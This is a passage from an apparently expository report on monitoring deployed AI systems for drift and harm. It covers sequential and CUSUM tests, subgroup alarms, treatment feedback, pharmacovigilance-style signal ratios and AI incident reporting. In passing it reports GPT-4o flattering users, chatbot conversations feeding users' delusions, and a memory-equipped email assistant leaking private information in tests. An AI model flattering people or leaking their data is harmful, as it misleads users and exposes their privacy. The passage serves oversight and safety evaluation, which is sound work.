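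The sample plan used a simpler rule, which acts on any month with sensitivity below 70%, meaning 16 or more misses. It would also react in the fourth month of this slide. The two rules differ in how often they raise false alarms and in how fast they respond to a sudden fall:

| Rule for one group of 50 cases a month | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a sudden fall to 70% | Average delay after a sudden fall to 60% |
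|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more misses in one month | 2.7 years | 2.3 months | 1.1 months |
| CUSUM with *k* = 3 and *h* = 5 | 16 years | 3.4 months | 1.4 months |

The chart cuts false alarms to about a sixth but takes roughly a month longer to detect a moderate fall. Lowering *h* would shorten the delay but bring back some false alarms. No choice of *k* and *h* removes this trade-off, so the clinicians affected by both kinds of error should help set them. For a severe and fast-moving illness, a false alarm every few years is a small burden.

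### A test that stays valid when someone checks it every month

A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when nothing has changed. A provider that runs one every month for a year has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing only once, at the end of the year, would keep that chance at 5%, but drift could harm patients in the meantime without being detected.

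A sequential test allows the provider to look every month. It compares two explanations: that the system still misses 20% of cases, or that it now misses 30%. For a month with *x* misses among 50 cases, the evidence for the second explanation over the first is

*Eₜ = (0.3 / 0.2)ˣ × (0.7 / 0.8)⁵⁰⁻ˣ*

A month with the usual 10 misses gives a figure of 0.28, a month with 15 gives about 4, and a month with 20 gives about 60. The provider multiplies the monthly figures together and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20.

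The rule works like a series of fair bets. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however many bets they make. Similarly, if the true miss rate is still 20% or lower and each month's cases are independent, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. In the six-month decline described above, the product passes 20 in the fourth month.

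The product can also fall very low during good months. After a normal year, a sudden fall to 60% would take five months to trigger the alarm instead of one. Starting a new test every month and adding up the results fixes this but weakens the guarantee. With an alarm limit of 20, a false alarm will eventually occur, though false alarms will be at least 20 months apart on average.

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, applied such tests to models that predict which US mortgage borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, and a model may look wrong even though it still picks out the right borrowers. Xu therefore tested the number of early repayments each month separately from which loans were repaid. The test on the number, which started in January 2016, raised an alarm in January 2018 for both a frozen model and one retrained every January. A test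 for a weaker link between scores and early repayment, run without restarts, raised no alarm for either model before the data ended in 2025. But a more sensitive version, restarted monthly, found a weaker link in the frozen model in April 2018.

A hospital that sees more cases than predicted may only need to adjust the predicted risks, but a weaker link between those risks and actual outcomes means the system is selecting the wrong patients.

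### Finding one harmed group among many tests

Across all patients, sensitivity in the hospital example rises from 80% to 80.9%. With 1,000 cases, the monthly figure varies by chance by about 1.3 points in either direction, so the increase could easily be luck. The main chart would look slightly better or unchanged.

In the harmed group, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is

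*√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057*, or 5.7 points.

The 20-point fall is about 3.5 standard errors. If the true sensitivity were still 80%, 20 or more misses would occur in about one month in 1,100. This assumes that the provider knows the sensitivity at launch precisely. If that figure also came from a single month of 50 cases, the fall would be only about 2.2 standard errors, which is one good reason to test each group on several hundred past cases before release.

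The provider does not know in advance where drift will appear, so it has to test many groups. If it tests five groups in each of 40 hospitals every month, it runs 200 tests a month, and at the 5% significance level about ten of them will raise an alarm even if nothing has changed. Staff who have to investigate that many false alarms every month will soon stop investigating.

The crudest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 200 tests must then meet a threshold of 0.025%, or one in 4,000. The harmed group's result would not meet it even if the provider pooled all 50 cases. A single hospital has no realistic chance of detecting the harm, because the group has just over one deteriorating patient there a month and the system misses one in five of them anyway.

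A better approach is to test each of the five groups across all 40 hospitals first. The significance threshold for each test is then 1%, which the one-in-1,100 result easily meets. The provider looks at individual hospitals only for a group whose test has raised an alarm, and runs a separate test on each hospital's total to catch local faults. The same correction works for the sequential test. With five groups, the limit rises from 20 to 100, and the alarm in the six-month slide comes in the fifth month instead of the fourth, but the chance of a false alarm in any of the five groups stays below 5% for as long as the tests run.

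For much larger sets of tests, Dolin and colleagues recommend SAFFRON and e-BH, methods that allow a few false alarms but limit their average share of all alarms.

All of this assumes that someone has listed the group. For unlisted groups, Dolin and colleagues propose labelling each prediction as correct or incorrect and running a two-sample test on patients' characteristics and these labels together. The test checks whether errors now fall on different kinds of patient, so it can raise an alarm even when average accuracy has not changed. In our example, however, the harmed group accounts for only 5% of cases, so a general test across hundreds of characteristics may well miss the harm. If a search suggests that a particular group is being harmed, the provider should confirm the result on the next month's patients.

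### When treatment changes the record

The calculations so far assume that the records include every case, but when an alert leads to treatment that works, the alert appears in the records as a false alarm.

Suppose that alerts enable staff to prevent deterioration in 400 of the 800 patients whom the system catches at launch. The records then contain 600 patients who deteriorated, of whom 400 had an alert and 200 did not. Measured sensitivity is 67%, although the system still catches 80% of the patients who need help. Successful prevention would therefore appear as a 13-point fall in sensitivity, which exceeds the plan's limit of 5 points.

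Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction. In terms of patient numbers, it is

*true sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (recorded cases + prevented cases)*

Here that gives 1 − 200 / (600 + 400) = 80%. The provider can't count prevented cases directly, so it estimates them from the increase in patients treated since the system was introduced and the effectiveness of the treatment. In the researchers' simulations, once alerts had raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the uncorrected figures were off by about 40% of the true value for sensitivity and about 65% for the share of alerts that were correct. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values.

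The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. Doctors treat sicker patients first, and if the records do not show how sick they were, the estimate will be wrong and no test can reveal the error. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, while a ward system may update its score every hour. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would give a more reliable answer, but Ansari and colleagues note that this is ethically problematic once staff rely on the alerts.

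Retraining then builds the distortion into the next model, a risk that Adam, Chang and colleagues described in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020). Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this process in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022). According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of patients without the outcome who correctly get no alert) after a single retraining, so it gave more false alarms. Whether retraining leads to false alarms or missed patients probably depends on the alert threshold. A provider that lowers the threshold to keep catching the same share of cases will get more false alarms, and one that leaves it alone may miss patients. In the simulations, a model for deaths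 and a model for kidney injury also reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% when used together.

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) found a milder effect in CHARTwatch, a deployed system that warns of patient deterioration. Contaminated records reduced AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. The losses added up over time, and a provider that retrains monthly could incur them twelve times a year. Colacci suggests removing the doubtful outcomes from the training data, which may help, although those outcomes often belong to the patients for whom the alert mattered most.

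### Late, missing and expensive labels

*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) notes that continuous manual labelling of outcomes costs too much and may cancel out the time that the AI saves. Where outcomes arrive late, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* recommends monitoring the inputs and paying for labels only when the inputs shift. This is sensible for a locked system. If the provider retrains the system, however, a shift in inputs should not be the only trigger for labelling, because the model may get worse while the inputs stay the same.

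Which patients get labels also matters. Suppose the hospital system alerts on the 800 cases it catches and on 10% of the 19,000 patients who stay well, for a total of 2,700 alerts. If staff confirm outcomes only for those patients, they can work out how many alerts were right but learn nothing about the 200 missed cases among the other 17,300 patients. A random review of 500 of those patients' charts would turn up about six missed cases. Reviewers will find more if they concentrate on patients who scored just below the threshold, but they must then correct for oversampling them.

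Dolin and colleagues describe several ways to manage with few labels:

- *Surrogate labels* replace the real outcome with something faster, such as a laboratory result, a billing code, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. A surrogate can itself drift. Transfer to intensive care, for instance, is a poor stand-in for deterioration in a month when intensive care is full.
- *Active labelling* sends reviewers to the cases likely to be most informative, often those on which the model is least certain. Some versions keep the two-sample test's error rate valid.
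- *Black box shift estimation* works out a change in P(Y) from the alerts alone.

The last of these is simple enough to do by hand. If the system alerts on 80% of patients who deteriorate and 10% of those who don't, then

*share who deteriorate = (share with alerts − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10)*

Suppose a system screens 20,000 patients for a condition, missing 20% of those who have it and wrongly flagging 10% of those who don't. If it flags 13.5% of patients at launch, an estimated 5% have the condition. If it later flags 17%, the estimate rises to 10%, or 2,000 patients. This holds only if both error rates are unchanged. For an adaptive system, they must be measured again for each new version, which requires labeled cases.

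Dolin and colleagues argue that formal tests of this kind should become standard because, unlike occasional manual checks, they have known error rates. The argument is persuasive for systems like the hospital one but weaker for language models, which the proposal leaves out. The researchers also list gradual performance decline in small groups as an unsolved problem. Before release, a provider could still write the chosen test and its limits into the FDA change control plan or the EU monitoring plan.

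### Changes in language models and assistants with memory

Companies that build on a hosted language model often cannot tell when the model changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to check. They sent the single letter "x" to a model every hour, asked for one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. They looked for unusually large differences in these probabilities from one day to the next. Over more than four months, they tracked 189 model services from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it made changes regularly.

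This method detects tiny changes and costs about 14 cents a year per service. It does not show whether a change helped, harmed or made no difference.

Other researchers have found that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The effect it studied was strong in May and absent from every run in June. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. That goes too far, because the software that serves a model can evidently alter its behaviour even if nobody retrains it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude model's behaviour shifted although Anthropic describes that version as fixed. The model used extended reasoning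 in 59% of runs in June and in all of them later. One of the measured biases halved while another stayed exactly the same, so a single summary score could have hidden the change.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. It describes this as happening without any version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the original study compared two explicitly different versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds that in the same study a single version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again, and any real change has to exceed that noise. It also describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful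 behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Stored memory can make an assistant less safe even if the model and its software stay the same. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) first tested an email assistant with memory on 1,867 real emails from the collapsing energy company Enron. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated, but they also accumulated for an assistant without memory, because the emails had become more sensitive. A simple chart of violations would have made this change in the inputs look like an effect of memory.

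The researchers then held the inputs constant. After every 200 interactions, they saved a copy of the assistant's memory and gave the assistant the same 40 requests with and without it. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe with memory, safe without it, and traceable to something stored. In simulated medical and university offices, violations rose as memory grew, reaching 30% to 50% of requests for designs that searched widely through old notes. The rate for a design that favoured recent notes mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The requests were chosen because they had caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Rates for randomly chosen requests were lower but also rose as memory grew.

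A fixed set of test requests is probably the most useful tool here, since it does for an assistant what a fixed set of past cases does for the hospital system. However, the requests will become outdated. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that people change how they write to a health assistant as they gain experience with it, and that waiting for complaints is unlikely to be enough.

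### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

A drift alarm is a reason to look for harm, but often there is none. If a hospital opens a ward for older patients, a two-sample test on age will detect drift in the first month, even though the system may serve those patients well. Many of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected may have affected nobody.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows that a model's accuracy can fall because treatment guided by it is working. If doctors previously gave nobody a preventive treatment and now give it to patients the model rates as high-risk, an effective treatment will lower those patients' risk, and the model's AUC will drop. The proof covers a simplified case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and everyone treated the same way before the model was introduced. Under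 the same conditions, a rising AUC would mean that the treatment was harming patients.

A system can cause harm without drifting if it performed poorly from the start. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis when outside researchers tested it at a large academic hospital. A chart comparing each month's performance with the launch month's would show a steady line and would not reveal the problem.

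Harm can also go unnoticed when the provider tracks the wrong measure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on data from the next six years. The model's average AUC rose from 0.860 to 0.875, but the average error in its forecast of the beds needed each day grew from 0.04 to 7.42. It still ranked patients well, but a hospital that relied on its bed forecasts would have opened the wrong number of beds.

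An update can take alerts away from one group by giving them to another. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) compared a retrained model with one that could also use laboratory results, when only the 20% of visits with the highest scores received an alert. With laboratory results in use, the share of patients who received an alert, among those who needed admission but had no results, fell by between 72% and 80% in every racial group. For those on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, it fell from 6.3% to 0.7%. Keeping the original model and adding laboratory results on top did not solve the problem. Patients without results kept their order relative to each other, but patients with results moved ahead of them. Changing how the list was filled worked better than any change to the model. The provider in the hospital example should therefore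 track who receives alerts as well as how the model scores patients.

Harm is hardest for these tests to detect when a prediction brings about its own outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst forecasts and lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, as the model predicted, so its AUC holds steady or improves. To discover the harm, the centre would have to compare survival among patients with fast-growing tumours before and after it adopted the model.

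## Finding signs of harm in reports and complaints

A drift test can find only the harms that someone has chosen to measure. Nurses, patients and relatives may notice and report problems that no monitoring plan lists. Drug regulators have decades of experience with such reports. US law has required manufacturers to report adverse reactions since 1962, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025). Regulators' methods could help with AI, although some of the assumptions behind them fail for a product that keeps changing.

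### From one report to a confirmed signal

Suppose a doctor sees liver damage in a patient who has just started a new medicine. The doctor sends a report to the manufacturer or a national regulator, giving the patient's age and sex, the medicine, the dates and what happened. In the EU, such reports go into a database called EudraVigilance, which received nearly 1.8 million reports about authorised medicines in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

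Staff then code the report by translating the doctor's words into standard terms from a medical dictionary. The terms must be narrow enough that a specific reaction isn't hidden among unrelated ones, but broad enough to keep similar cases together. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends the second most specific level of the dictionary. It treats two terms as synonyms if a doctor without specialist help could not be expected to choose between them.

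The next step is to remove duplicates. A doctor, a patient and a manufacturer may all report the same reaction, and follow-up reports add more entries. EudraVigilance holds over 31.2 million reports on nearly 17.9 million cases, so counting each report as a separate patient would greatly overstate the number of people affected.

A computer then screens every pairing of a medicine and a reaction, often monthly, and flags those reported unusually often. Experts review the flagged pairs under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017). They check whether the reaction is already known, whether it began after the patient took the medicine, and whether another illness could explain it. The evidence that the medicine caused the reaction is stronger if the reaction stopped when the patient stopped the medicine and came back when they restarted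 it. Experts also look for consistent timing across patients, worse reactions at higher doses and a plausible biological mechanism.

If the evidence is good enough, the reviewers validate the signal. A designated national expert or authority then has 30 days to decide whether the EU's drug safety committee should examine it. A signal that passes this step is called "confirmed", but this means only that it deserves further investigation. The committee may still find no causal link.

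Few potential signals reach the committee. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, and the committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, of which the agency had validated 33 and member states 27. If most of the 33 came from that year's reviews, about 3% of the potential signals the agency reviewed reached the committee.

### Comparing shares of reports

Imagine that hospitals send reports about all their AI systems to one database. It holds 300 reports about the hospital warning system and 3,000 about all other systems.

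| | Missed deterioration | Any other problem | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning system | *a* = 24 | *b* = 276 | 300 |
| All other systems | *c* = 60 | *d* = 2,940 | 3,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares the share of reports that concern missed deterioration:

*PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.08 / 0.02 = 4.0*

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

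*ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (24 / 276) / (60 / 2,940) ≈ 4.3*

The two are close whenever the problem makes up a small share of reports. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is

*exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]*,

or about 2.6 to 6.9. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what we would expect if the system and the problem were unrelated. With *N* as the total number of reports,

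*χ² = N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] ≈ 40*.

A more cautious formula gives about 37. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression* applies the same formula to a rare drug reaction.

*Quarterly persistence as a signal prioritization framework in FAERS* lists the usual screening thresholds: at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, a chi-squared of at least 4, and a lower limit for the odds ratio above 1. The hospital system exceeds all of them. It also exceeds the stricter minimum of ten reports that the study uses to identify better-supported signals.

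As with drift alarms, a stricter threshold produces fewer false signals but can miss real harms. The European Medicines Agency advises against setting the cut-off for the lower limit above 1, because a higher cut-off could hide a reaction that raises risk only modestly. It suggests controlling false signals by requiring more reports instead.

Small counts need special care, because a single report can produce an alarming ratio. Suppose a rarely used system has prompted so few reports that we would expect only 0.25 of them to concern missed deterioration. One such report gives an observed-to-expected ratio of 4, the same as 40 reports where we expected 10. A database with thousands of products and problems will contain many ratios of the first kind by luck alone. Analysts therefore shrink ratios towards 1, the value for a product with an average share of such reports. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*,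 a study of diabetes medicines, does this by adding half a report to each count:

*shrunk ratio = (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)*

The single report's ratio falls from 4.0 to 2.0, while the ratio based on 40 reports falls only to 3.9. For the warning system, the expected count is 300 × 84 / 3,300 = 7.6, and the ratio falls from 3.1 to 3.0. This ratio starts below 4.0 because the expected count includes the system's own reports. Shrinkage barely changes signals based on many reports, but it can delay the discovery of a real harm that few people have reported.

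### What a high ratio leaves open

The calculation uses only reports, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that the warning system misses four times as many patients as other systems. Reports about one problem also affect the ratio for another. If the provider fixed a display fault that had caused 150 of the other 276 reports, the 24 reports would make up 16% of the total and the ratio would double to 8, although the system missed no more patients than before.

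The comparison group is a bigger problem. Screening works for medicines because the rest of the database covers a wide mix of products, most of them unrelated to the reaction in question. The 3,000 other reports here may mostly concern tools for billing, dictation or reading scans, which aren't meant to detect deteriorating patients and so can't miss them. Suppose 400 of them concern rival warning systems, and 40 of those describe missed deterioration. The ratio against these rivals is 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8, which is no longer alarming.

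The ratio also depends on how staff code reports and whether they remove duplicates. If staff had filed 12 of the 24 reports under "late alert", the ratio would be 2.0, only just at the threshold. If eight of the 24 were duplicates, removing them would leave 16 of 292 reports and a ratio of 2.7. Publicity about a safety concern can also inflate the count, even when the concern proves unfounded.

Even so, a high ratio is a good reason to investigate further. The European Medicines Agency notes that these ratios tend to be higher for reactions where later studies find a larger increase in risk.

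In the hospital example, however, the signal would probably lead reviewers to the wrong problem. Suppose the 24 reports arrived over the first six months, when the system missed about 1,170 deteriorating patients. The reports would cover about 2% of those patients. About 95 of the missed patients were in the harmed group, so about two reports would concern that group, below the usual minimum of three. Reviewers would investigate missed deterioration in general and find that the system now misses slightly fewer patients than at launch.

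### Reports and health records

Regulators call a reporting system passive because it relies on people to suspect a link and report it. Active surveillance uses the health records of everyone who took a medicine to count how many had a particular illness, then compares them with similar people who did not take it. This gives a rate of harm, which reports cannot provide. Gailmard and colleagues cite the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US system that finds signals faster by testing records repeatedly as they arrive. However, active surveillance usually looks only for illnesses chosen in advance.

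Doctors' reports were poorly suited to revealing that the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks. Many older people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor had little reason to blame a painkiller. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with another painkiller, naproxen, but Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart.

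Researchers led by David Graham of the FDA later studied the records of about 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente in California who had taken painkillers of this general type between 1999 and 2001. The odds of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death were about 1.6 times as high on rofecoxib as on celecoxib, a rival drug. The team presented early results in August 2004. The next month, Merck withdrew rofecoxib after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes on the drug as on placebo. Since the records ran only to the end of 2001, routine checks of them might have detected the risk much sooner.

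Reports were more useful for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) recount that doctors first described individual cases, and that later analysis of the US vaccine reporting database linked the added risk to younger men. One of the two studies they cite for this in fact used an Israeli health organisation's records, which allowed the researchers to calculate rates. They knew to look for myocarditis because doctors already suspected a link, and they found about two cases per 100,000 vaccinated people, but about 11 per 100,000 among men aged 16 to 29.

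The two sources could work together in the same way for the hospital system. The monitoring plan already covers active surveillance, because the hospitals send in all alerts and outcomes. But a test for listed groups will miss the harmed patients if they share a kidney disease that nobody listed. If two nurses mentioned that disease in their reports, the provider would have a reason to check it against six months of records.

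### Reporting systems proposed for AI

Several proposals in 2025 applied these ideas to AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends requiring developers to report certain harms and allowing users to report others. It recommends starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have produced so many trivial reports that serious ones were hard to find. Gailmard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after reviewing US reporting systems for medicines, aircraft, cars and cybersecurity. They would also send reports about medical AI to the FDA's existing systems instead of building a separate one.

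Both groups worry about underreporting, because it happens even when reporting is mandatory. One remedy, used in aviation, is to let pilots report safety problems confidentially to NASA and give those who do some protection from penalties. A nurse who ignored an alert, or a hospital that had turned the alert threshold down, might need similar protection to report honestly.

A short list of reportable events can help find harms that nobody expected if it names results, such as death or serious injury, and does not specify their causes. A hospital would then report a death after a missed alert without having to know what went wrong in the software.

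The California report by Bommasani and colleagues suggests that developers could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing their products thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. This fits adaptive systems badly, because the exemption would remove the duty to report just as the provider's test results were going out of date. The hospital system, for example, would have passed such tests, with a sensitivity of 80% for everyone at launch.

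Dai and colleagues propose a more specific design, which they call *aggregated individual reporting*. People who use or are affected by a particular AI system report their experiences with it, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns in them lead to action. The administrator could be the provider, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a charity. A provider can fix the system directly but may prefer to ignore bad news. An outsider has more reason to publish but knows less about the system and may run out of money.

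Analysing reports together goes beyond what an ordinary complaints desk does. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from analysing these complaints together, although academics have found troubling patterns in them. By contrast, the FairFare project pooled pay data from drivers for ride-hailing apps, and its figures helped drivers to organise and led to new legislation.

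Social media can also reveal, by accident, that many people have noticed the same problem. When OpenAI's GPT-4o update began flattering users in April 2025, likes and reposts quickly made this obvious. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues suggest that these accounts had less effect partly because readers took them as individual stories, but the researchers accept that the problem was also harder to fix. Harm to a small group of hospital patients is even less likely to get wide attention on social media.

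Statistical tests can detect some patterns in reports. In one design, rejected loan applicants report their suspicions to a charity, along with their ethnicity, age and other characteristics. The charity then tests whether any group files more reports than its share of applicants would predict. In the hospital example, the harmed group makes up 5% of deteriorating patients. It accounts for 5% of missed cases at launch and about 10% after six months. Telling 10% from 5% with reasonable confidence requires roughly 100 to 200 reports, which would take two to four years to collect at four a month. The cumulative-sum chart on hospital records needed four months.

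The loan design also works only if groups do not differ too much in how readily they report. That may not hold if, for instance, some patients' families do not speak the hospital's language. Malicious or careless reports could also distort the results, and many people will never hear that they can file a report. Free-text reports may therefore be most useful for describing what went wrong. In another study by members of the same team, doctors' comments on an AI note-taking tool revealed types of error that could affect patient safety. A hospital can act on that information without knowing the exact error rate.

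### Sorting incident types into phases

Public databases of AI incidents mostly draw on news stories and are tiny by the standards of medicine. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, argue that such databases cannot measure risk, but may still help experts to judge how a type of harm is developing. Health agencies did something similar during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they declared phases because case counts were too unreliable for precise estimates. The researchers propose six phases:

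1. *No evidenced occurrence*: nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
2. *Rare occurrence*: incidents appear now and then.
3. *Rapid expansion and unmitigated*: incidents grow faster than use of the technology.
4. *Endemic and unmitigated*: incidents settle at a persistently high rate.
5. *Endemic and mitigated*: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
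6. *Rare and mitigated*: controls keep incidents infrequent and minor.

Knowing which phase a type of incident is in would help an authority decide where to focus its effort. It might only monitor a rare type but order audits for one that is becoming more common.

The researchers first tried to assign phases by formula. They corrected incident counts for late reporting, divided them by a measure of use where they had one, and adjusted for media attention where it seemed to matter. Self-driving cars allowed a real test, because California requires companies to report every collision during testing and the miles their cars drive. The phases that the formula derived from news-based incidents matched those from the mandatory reports in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was

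*(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062*.

This is strong evidence against using news-based counts to estimate risk, even after careful adjustment. There is much weaker support for the alternative of having a panel of experts interpret the incidents. The researchers show that a reader of the incident reports can tell when the company Cruise began to operate widely in California and when it stopped. But they read the reports themselves, in a paper that also analyses the mandatory data, and they accept that their reading identifies changes in the number of cars on the road, not in how safe each car was.

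The researchers' study of deepfakes shows how much the classification depends on judgement. The formula placed recent deepfake incidents in the "endemic and mitigated" phase. The researchers chose "endemic and unmitigated" instead, because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk at a structural level. That may well be the better label, but a company facing stricter rules because of it would want to know who chose it and why.

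The phases also describe types of incident across a whole field, so missed deterioration could be "endemic and mitigated" across all warning systems while one system is getting worse for one group of patients. An authority could use the phases to choose which systems to inspect, but it would still need each provider's own data to find the harm.

### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

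A medicine usually has the same composition for years, so analysts can combine reports from 2015 and 2025. The European Medicines Agency says most routine screening assumes that the link between a medicine and a reaction stays constant over time. It names exceptions, such as manufacturing faults and new patterns of misuse, and suggests watching for changes in how often people report a reaction. Adaptive systems, however, normally change. If the hospital system were retrained every week, each version would attract about one report of missed deterioration, too few for any screening rule.

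Late reports make this worse. In the self-driving data, incidents entered the record an average of 170 days after they happened, though some very late reports probably raise that average. If a provider retrains its system monthly, it will have replaced the version involved in an incident five or six times before a report arrives 170 days later.

The obvious solution is for every report to record which version of the system was running at the time. The software can add this automatically, so a nurse filing a report doesn't need to know it. Abraham and colleagues similarly recommend that incident reports include details of the system and how its operator deployed it. Knowing the version, analysts could screen each version's reports separately, or combine reports for versions that treat nearly all test cases the same way. A provider that keeps old versions can also run a patient's readings through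 last month's model to see whether it would have raised an alert. The comparable test for a drug is less safe because it requires giving the patient the medicine again.

Version stamps show when reports increased, but not why. Suppose 18 of the 24 reports concerned the last two versions, which accounted for 100 of all 300 reports. The ratio would be 9 for those versions and 1.5 for the earlier ones. But the system was missing slightly fewer patients by then, so the most likely explanation would be a change in who was reporting, perhaps after a newspaper story or a staff meeting at one hospital.

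Exposure, meaning how many people use a product and how much, is often unknown for AI. The number of reports depends on three things:

*reports = people exposed × rate of harm × share of harm that people report*

For the hospital system over six months, this is roughly 6,000 deteriorating patients × 0.195 × 0.02, or about 24 reports. If 20 more hospitals bought the system, reports would rise by half even though it was no more dangerous. Regulators can estimate exposure to a medicine from sales or prescriptions. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to rely on how many people had starred the relevant software on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which is a poor measure of how often people use it.

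Providers could supply usage denominators, such as the number of patients each version scores each month, to turn counts of reports into rates. For self-driving cars, for example, the number of incidents reported in the news stayed about level from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per mile appeared to fall, although the fall could easily be chance. The denominator must also fit the harm. For missed deterioration, it should be the number of patients who deteriorate, because dividing by all 20,000 patients scored each month would make the system look safer if hospitals began to score healthier people. Even with a perfect denominator, the provider would not know what share of harm people report, and would have to estimate it by checking a random sample of records.

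People often do not notice that an AI system has harmed them. A patient can see a rash, but nobody sees that an updated system has failed to give an alert the previous version would have given. A rejected borrower does not know how the bank's software treated similar applicants. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, add that young children and some older people may not understand what a chatbot is or what its makers want, and that harms such as emotional dependence build up over months. Users in these situations may well describe the product as a friend instead of complaining about it.

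In medicine too, victims sometimes cannot recognise a harm, as rofecoxib shows. In both fields, someone then has to look for it in records that cover everyone, or in a random sample of cases. Providers can also let parents, other relatives and clinicians report on a user's behalf. Publishing summaries of reports may help too, because users in earlier research were often unsure whether a system's behaviour counted as harm until they knew how it had treated other people. But summaries can encourage people to report whatever is already in the news, so analysts should track reports made before and after publication separately.

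Finally, an assistant with stored memory can treat two users differently even when both use the same version. A single reporting ratio for that version would then average over many slightly different products. An engineer who repeated a user's request on a fresh account might also see nothing wrong.

A stamp for such a system has to identify the user's stored memory as well as the software. The assistant could save a copy of both when someone files a report, so that engineers can repeat the request with and without the memory, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did in their tests. That copy may contain years of private conversation. The EU tells those who submit reports to EudraVigilance to mask or omit certain personal data, but masking could remove the note that caused the problem. As a reasonable compromise, the provider could run the comparison with the user's consent, delete the copy afterwards,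 and send the reporting database only the result, the version number and a short description of the harm.

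## Showing that the system caused the harm without finding a fault in it

When monitoring or reports suggest that a system is harming people, the provider has to find out whether the system is the cause. It may also want to know what inside the system is responsible, but it can show that the system caused the harm without knowing this, though people often assume otherwise. In the hospital example, the provider can show that its updates cause extra misses by comparing the six-month version with the launch version, even if it doesn't know which of the model's learned values changed the scores.

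### Causes that doctors accepted before they could explain them

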